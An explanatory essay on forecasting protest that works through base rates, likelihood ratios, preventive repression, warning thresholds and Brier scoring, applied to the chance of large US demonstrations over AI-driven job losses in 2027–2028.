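Even a real forecast that was right about 88% of protest days and 88% of quiet days would give mostly false alarms where protest is rare, as Goldstone's instability model did. In a city with protests on 1% of days, only about 7% of the forecast's protest warnings would be correct.

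Improving on this work has also become harder. Twitter's terms at the time barred researchers from using its data to predict protests, which is one reason the study looked only at past ones. In early 2023 the company, now called X, began charging for the data access that academics had relied on. Papageorgiou and colleagues think language models could identify grievances and tactics in posts better than older methods. But automated accounts were already posting about protests, and cheap AI-written posts make it even riskier to infer the number of angry people from the number of messages.

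### When governments act on the warning

Governments can read the same posts and act to prevent a protest, which can make a good forecast look wrong. In March 2011 the authorities in Zimbabwe saw signs of a planned opposition march, sent out riot police and arrested organizers, and no march took place. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Surveillance of Repression* to explain why preventive repression makes protest harder to predict.

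In their model, an opposition group can announce a protest, plan it secretly or do nothing, and the government blocks any protest whose chance of happening it puts above some threshold. Suppose that threshold is 30%. The government could easily block an announced march, so organizers plan in secret or give up. The protests that take place are ones the government thought unlikely. An outside forecaster with the same information could never correctly give a protest more than a 30% chance of happening.

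Andirin and colleagues studied security alerts that a risk company, Crisis24, wrote for business travelers between 2010 and 2019. In the average country, the company's analysts had warned in advance of just under half of the protests they recorded. Adding data from internet searches, news and social media improved the predictions only slightly, probably because the analysts already followed many of the same sources.

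Events in Bahrain fit the model. During martial law in the spring of 2011, protests continued, but the alerts largely stopped giving advance notice of them. However, the company recorded mainly prominent protests. In Iran, it captured only 24% of the large-city protests in a more detailed academic list. Smaller protests probably get less advance publicity, so the share of all protests that an outsider could have anticipated may be well below half.

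Repression should matter less for marches over AI in rich democracies, where organizers can usually advertise a date without being arrested. But concessions can affect a forecaster's record similarly. Muthiah and colleagues note that people may cancel a protest if the government deals with their complaint in time. If a union plans a march against layoffs but calls it off because the employer cancels the layoffs the day before, a forecast of the march would count as a false alarm even though the warning was sound.

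American organizers gain more from publicity than from secrecy, so if nobody has announced a large demonstration over AI and jobs, a crowd of 100,000 next week is very unlikely. But Chile went from a fare increase to a national uprising in twelve days, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence about the following month. A movement could start as late as 4 December 2028 and still meet the example question's requirement of four large weeks. Until that autumn, the lack of an announced march should lower the probability only slightly.

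## Turn the evidence into a probability

The example question is whether American demonstrations over work, pay or prospects lost to AI will draw at least 100,000 people a week in four weeks of some eight-week period in 2027 or 2028. The rough starting probability, based on earlier American movements, was 1.5%. A forecaster can split that probability into parts and adjust each only as far as the evidence justifies.

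### Onset and persistence

For this question, onset means the first week in which qualifying demonstrations draw 100,000 people. Persistence means at least three more such weeks within the same eight-week period. The chance of a Yes is the chance of onset multiplied by the chance of persistence after onset.

Since 2017, roughly eight causes have each drawn 100,000 Americans to protests in a single week, among them women's rights, climate change, gun control, the separation of migrant families and police killings. At that rate, about 1.6 would appear in two years. If one in twenty were about losing work to AI, the chance of onset would be about 8%. One or two of the eight met the four-week requirement, so the chance of persistence after onset is about 19% (1.5 divided by 8).

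| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that drew 100,000 people in a week, 2017–2026 | About 8 | Measured, but only roughly |
| Share of such causes that would be about losing work to AI | 1 in 20 | Judgment |
| Chance of onset in two years | 8% | Calculated from the two rows above |
| Chance of persistence after onset | 19% | Measured from eight cases, one of them doubtful |
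| Chance of both | 1.5% | Calculated |

The result matches the starting probability because both calculations use the same one or two lasting movements and the same guess about AI. Splitting the probability into onset and persistence makes new evidence easier to use, though it adds no evidence itself. A wave of layoffs should mainly raise the chance of onset. A first march where most people came with their coworkers should raise the chance of persistence. Once turnout in a first week reaches 100,000, onset has occurred, so the forecast should rise to about 19% that day.

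### What one alarm is worth

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears when the event is coming than when it is not. To apply it, a forecaster converts the current probability into odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. The forecaster then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds, and divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get the new probability.

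The IMF model of unrest shows how much a good general alarm should raise the estimated odds of unrest. Unrest followed 30.8% of the model's alarms (odds of 0.445) and occurred in 16.1% of all country-years (odds of 0.192). Dividing the first odds by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

For an event with a 2% risk, an equally good alarm raises the odds from 0.0204 to 0.047, a probability of about 4.5%. If the model's precision was really 26%, as its balanced accuracy implies, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8 and the new probability to 3.6%. The absence of an alarm would lower a 2% risk to about 0.9%, because the model gave no alarm in 29% of the cases where unrest followed and in 69% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.42.

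The forecast below assigns a ratio of 1 to an IMF-style alarm for the United States, which leaves the probability unchanged. Such an alarm would be based mainly on recent protests that the starting probability already accounts for.

### Signs that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each sign adds information that the others don't. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 1,000 towns have a movement, and researchers checked every town for two warning signs.

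| Sign | Towns with a movement (20) | Towns without one (980) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs | 12 | 196 | 3 |
| Many people blaming AI | 12 | 196 | 3 |
| Both | 11 | 180 | 3 |

Of the 191 towns that had layoffs and where people blamed AI, 11 (5.8%) had a movement. The risk was also 5.8% across all towns with layoffs. Blame added nothing to the forecast because people blamed AI in nearly all of these towns. A forecaster who multiplied the two ratios would get 9 and raise the risk from 2% to 15.5%, instead of 5.8%.

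Most indicators of grievance over AI probably overlap. Layoffs, news about layoffs, worry in surveys and angry union statements could all come from the same few company announcements, so it is safer to give them one likelihood ratio as a group. A second indicator should raise that ratio only if, among places that already show the first, the second is more common where a movement follows than where none does.

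Signs can also be stronger evidence together than separately, as phones and downturns were in Africa. Strong unions in a city with many layoffs may therefore deserve a higher likelihood ratio than either fact alone would suggest.

### A forecast for December 2026

The grievance indicators get a likelihood ratio of 1 because the initial guess of one in twenty already accounts for weak hiring of young workers, and because no national wave of layoffs had begun.

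The organization indicators deserve slightly more weight. Besides the hundreds of local groups fighting data centers, a national coalition across several causes had started to form, with a shared protest date. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page for the 20 October protest, lists 18 partner groups, including the labor union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch.

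The protesters, though, wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Marchers with those aims would not count toward the example question. The coalition could take up layoffs later, so I apply a ratio of 1.3, which raises the chance of onset from 8% to about 10%. Nobody has yet held a series of large marches over AI and jobs, so the 19% for persistence stays the same. The chance of both is now about 2%.

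That figure doesn't account for a sudden collapse in office work, because none happened in the years used to calculate the base rate. In June 2026, eleven forecasters on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that US employment in finance, insurance, and professional and technical services would fall by more than 1% (roughly 170,000 jobs) in a single month before 2030. Spreading that 6% evenly over three and a half years gives about 3.5% for the two years of the example question.

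Forecasters may be underestimating this risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. Faster progress does not necessarily mean faster layoffs, as 2026 showed, but doubling the 3.5% to 7% seems a reasonable precaution. A recession could also cause such a fall without AI.

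If such a collapse made a qualifying movement five times as likely, the chance of a movement would rise from 2% to 10%. With a 7% chance of a collapse, the full forecast is 7% of 10% plus 93% of 2%, or about 2.5%. The factor of five is a guess. It is higher than anything in the studies of economic shocks, where the largest budget cuts were associated with about three times as much unrest, because a collapse in office work could affect both whether a movement starts and whether it lasts.

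### How much the base rate matters

The guess of one in twenty could be far off. None of the eight causes since 2017 was about losing work to AI, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 30%. The table therefore applies the same updates to three starting points.

| Assumption | Starting probability | Forecast after updating |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting movement in ten years, and 1 in 50 about AI and work | 0.4% | 0.6% |
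| One or two in ten years, and 1 in 20 about AI and work | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Two in ten years, and 1 in 5 about AI and work | 7% | 11% |

The highest forecast is about 18 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the assumed share. Two careful people could therefore publish 1% and 8% even if they agreed on every indicator. Forecasters should give the share they assumed along with their number, so that others can see where they disagree. The third row is hard to defend in late 2026, because it implies that AI and work would account for as many large movements as any established cause.

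### Readings that would change the forecast

The thresholds in this table are judgments, since no movement over AI and work exists to test them on. Setting them in advance still helps, because it stops a forecaster from deciding after a dramatic news story that the story was the sign to watch for.

| Indicator | Source | Lead time | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
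| Dismissals of experienced staff | State layoff notices, payroll data | Weeks to months | Several notices of 1,000 or more in one occupation and region within three months | A year without such a cluster |
| Young workers' employment gap | Updates of the ADP payroll study | One to three years | The gap widens by a point a month | The gap shrinks for six months |
| Shared blame | Repeated surveys, union demands | Weeks to months | Twice as many workers say AI cost them a job, and most name the same target | Fewer say so, or they blame many different targets |
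| Government decisions | Budgets, bills, vetoes | Days to weeks | A government denies or cuts help for displaced workers | A government pays generous, lasting support |
| Union contracts | Contract expiry dates, strike votes | Months to years | A high-turnout vote fails to win limits on AI, and the union turns to street protest | Employers agree to job guarantees |
| Coalitions | Organizers' calls, union budgets | Weeks to months | A national union federation sets several march dates and pays for transport | Unions stay out, or the coalition drops jobs as an issue |
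| Repeat turnout | Crowd Counting Consortium | Weeks | Marches over AI and jobs draw 10,000 people two months in a row | Each date draws a smaller crowd |

Suppose that in March 2027 several insurers in one region dismiss 20,000 claims workers, and a union federation calls marches on three Saturdays. The layoffs alone might justify a likelihood ratio of 2 and the march dates a ratio of 3. But the federation is reacting to the layoffs, so the evidence overlaps, and a combined ratio of 4 is safer than multiplying the two to get 6. That raises the chance of onset from 10% to 31%. Because the workers have an organization and several planned marches, the chance of persistence might rise to 30%. Multiplying the two chances gives a forecast of about 9%, so No would still be by far the most likely outcome, even after such prominent news.

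The forecast should also fall as time runs out. If 2027 ends without a movement and the indicators are unchanged, about half the risk has passed, so 2.5% becomes roughly 1.3%.

### When to issue a warning

Whether a probability justifies warning people depends on how they would act on it. Let C be the harm from a false alarm and L the harm that an early warning would prevent. If the event has probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C from warning and p × L from staying silent. Warning is therefore the better choice when p is greater than C/(C + L).

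Suppose a state labor department would respond to a warning by hiring mediators and preparing emergency payments for displaced workers. This preparation would waste $2 million if no movement came and avert $50 million in losses if one did. The department should act when the probability of a movement exceeds 2/(2 + 50), or 3.8%.

At the forecast of 2.5%, the expected cost is $1.95 million for warning and $1.25 million for not warning, so the department should wait. At 4.5%, the expected cost is $1.91 million for warning and $2.25 million for not warning, so it should warn. A sign no better than the IMF's alarm can therefore change the right decision, even though the event remains very unlikely.

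At a probability of exactly 3.8%, 25 of every 26 warnings would be false alarms. The department has to tell people this in advance, or they may stop listening after a few false alarms. C should include lost trust and the risk that police use a warning to suppress lawful protest. L includes only losses that the warning would avert, and a peaceful march is not a loss. If officials could do nothing useful with an early warning, L would be zero and no probability would justify a warning.

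### How to score the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. The Metaculus forecasters who put 75% on the protest tracker question, which resolved No, scored 0.75², or 0.5625. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Some sites add the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every figure, so scores from different sites may not be comparable.

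A forecast of 2.5% on the example question will score 0.0006 if the answer is No and 0.95 if it is Yes. Either result would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. If 2.5% is exactly right, the answer will be No 39 times in 40 and Yes once.

Even over many questions about rare events, a bad forecaster can get a good Brier score. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 2.5%, and 25 of them resolve Yes. Someone who always says 2.5% gets an average Brier score of 0.0244. Someone who always says 0% misses every event but does nearly as well, with 0.0250, while someone who always says 10% gets 0.0300. The logarithmic score separates the first two much better, so reporting both scores is worthwhile for rare events.

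A forecaster can learn faster by adding easier questions, such as asking every three months whether any American demonstration over AI and jobs will reach 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people. Demonstrations will reach the lower thresholds more often, and a forecaster whose probabilities for those are consistently too high is probably also too high on the largest.

Forecasts about small crowds can also be hard to score, because reports of a crowd's size differ. On 21 November 2026, the campaign group PauseAI marched through London to demand a pause in advanced AI development. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about 1,000 people, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds. A 60% forecast that the march would reach 1,000 people scores 0.16 on the first count and 0.36 on the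 second.

### Published predictions of unrest over AI

The best-known prediction is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. For late 2026, it describes turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers, widespread fear about jobs, and "a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC".

News reports up to early December 2026 describe no protest in Washington near that size. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI considers the London march its largest so far, but it drew a tenth as many people and was in a different country. Another London march, on 5 December, drew hundreds. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that organizers claimed up to 500 people at a march past the offices of several AI companies earlier in the year.

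With a few weeks of the year left, the scenario's prediction of a march looks wrong, at least about the date. It cannot be given a Brier score because it had no probability attached. The scenario shows one path in detail, and AI Futures Project considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI but expected that it would probably take longer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If protest were delayed in proportion, the march would come in late 2027, but protest may not keep pace with AI at all. The scenario was closer on jobs than on how people would respond, since young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall.

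Forecasting platforms have mostly been right about small protests, but their forecasts of big ones have yet to be tested. In late 2024, traders on Manifold put 5% on *Will a protest attracting 10,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?* and 13% on *Will a protest attracting 1000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Almost certainly neither protest happened, given that PauseAI first drew about 1,000 people two years later. The forecasts' squared errors would then be 0.0025 and 0.017. Such low errors were easy to achieve because the deadlines were only months or weeks away and nobody had announced a large march.

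Long-range forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave a 48% chance to a 100,000-person "anti-AI" protest before 2030, while the site's *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* stood at 19%. The narrower market had only nine traders, so the gap may be partly due to chance. By December 2025 the broader question had risen to 74%, although no protest of even 10,000 people had taken place in a Western country.

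These prices roughly agree with the 10% chance of onset in the worked forecast. Traders on Manifold's *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest* gave job displacement a 45% chance of being the main theme of the first AI protest to reach 100,000 people, and human extinction 5%. Multiplying the 74% chance of a protest that size within four years by 45% gives a 33% chance of one about jobs, or about 18% within two years. If half of that risk is in the United States, the two-year chance there is about 9%. The agreement is reassuring but weak, because few people traded on the theme and the US share is a guess.

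Another forecast correctly anticipated anger over AI but expected it to appear at the ballot box. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that opposition to data centers would spread rapidly across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. Its staff graded this prediction partly right in October, before the vote. The November ballot measures suggest it deserves a higher grade, though the opposition's effect on races between candidates is still uncertain. Of the 69 predictions the review has graded, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The predictions did not include probabilities, so this record shows how often they came true but not whether the forecasters were overconfident.

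Timothy Heath, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that AI could push educated professionals into leading a revolt by people who are already discontented. He relies on Turchin and Goldstone's work, in which about 75% of past societies with falling living standards and too many would-be elites suffered some kind of political collapse. Heath gives neither a date nor a probability, so no outcome could prove him wrong. We also can't use the 75% as a forecast for the United States without knowing how the researchers chose those societies. If they started with famous collapses and then looked for causes, they would have missed many countries that had the same problems and stayed calm.

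Expert panels offer little help so far. Todd's comparison covers forecasts of what AI systems can do, and no major panel appears to have published a probability of mass protest over AI and jobs. Experts may predict layoffs more accurately than superforecasters because they understand AI better, but they have no comparable record of predicting protests. A panel could ask AI specialists for the probability of a sudden wave of layoffs and protest researchers for the probability of a movement given such a wave, then multiply the two.
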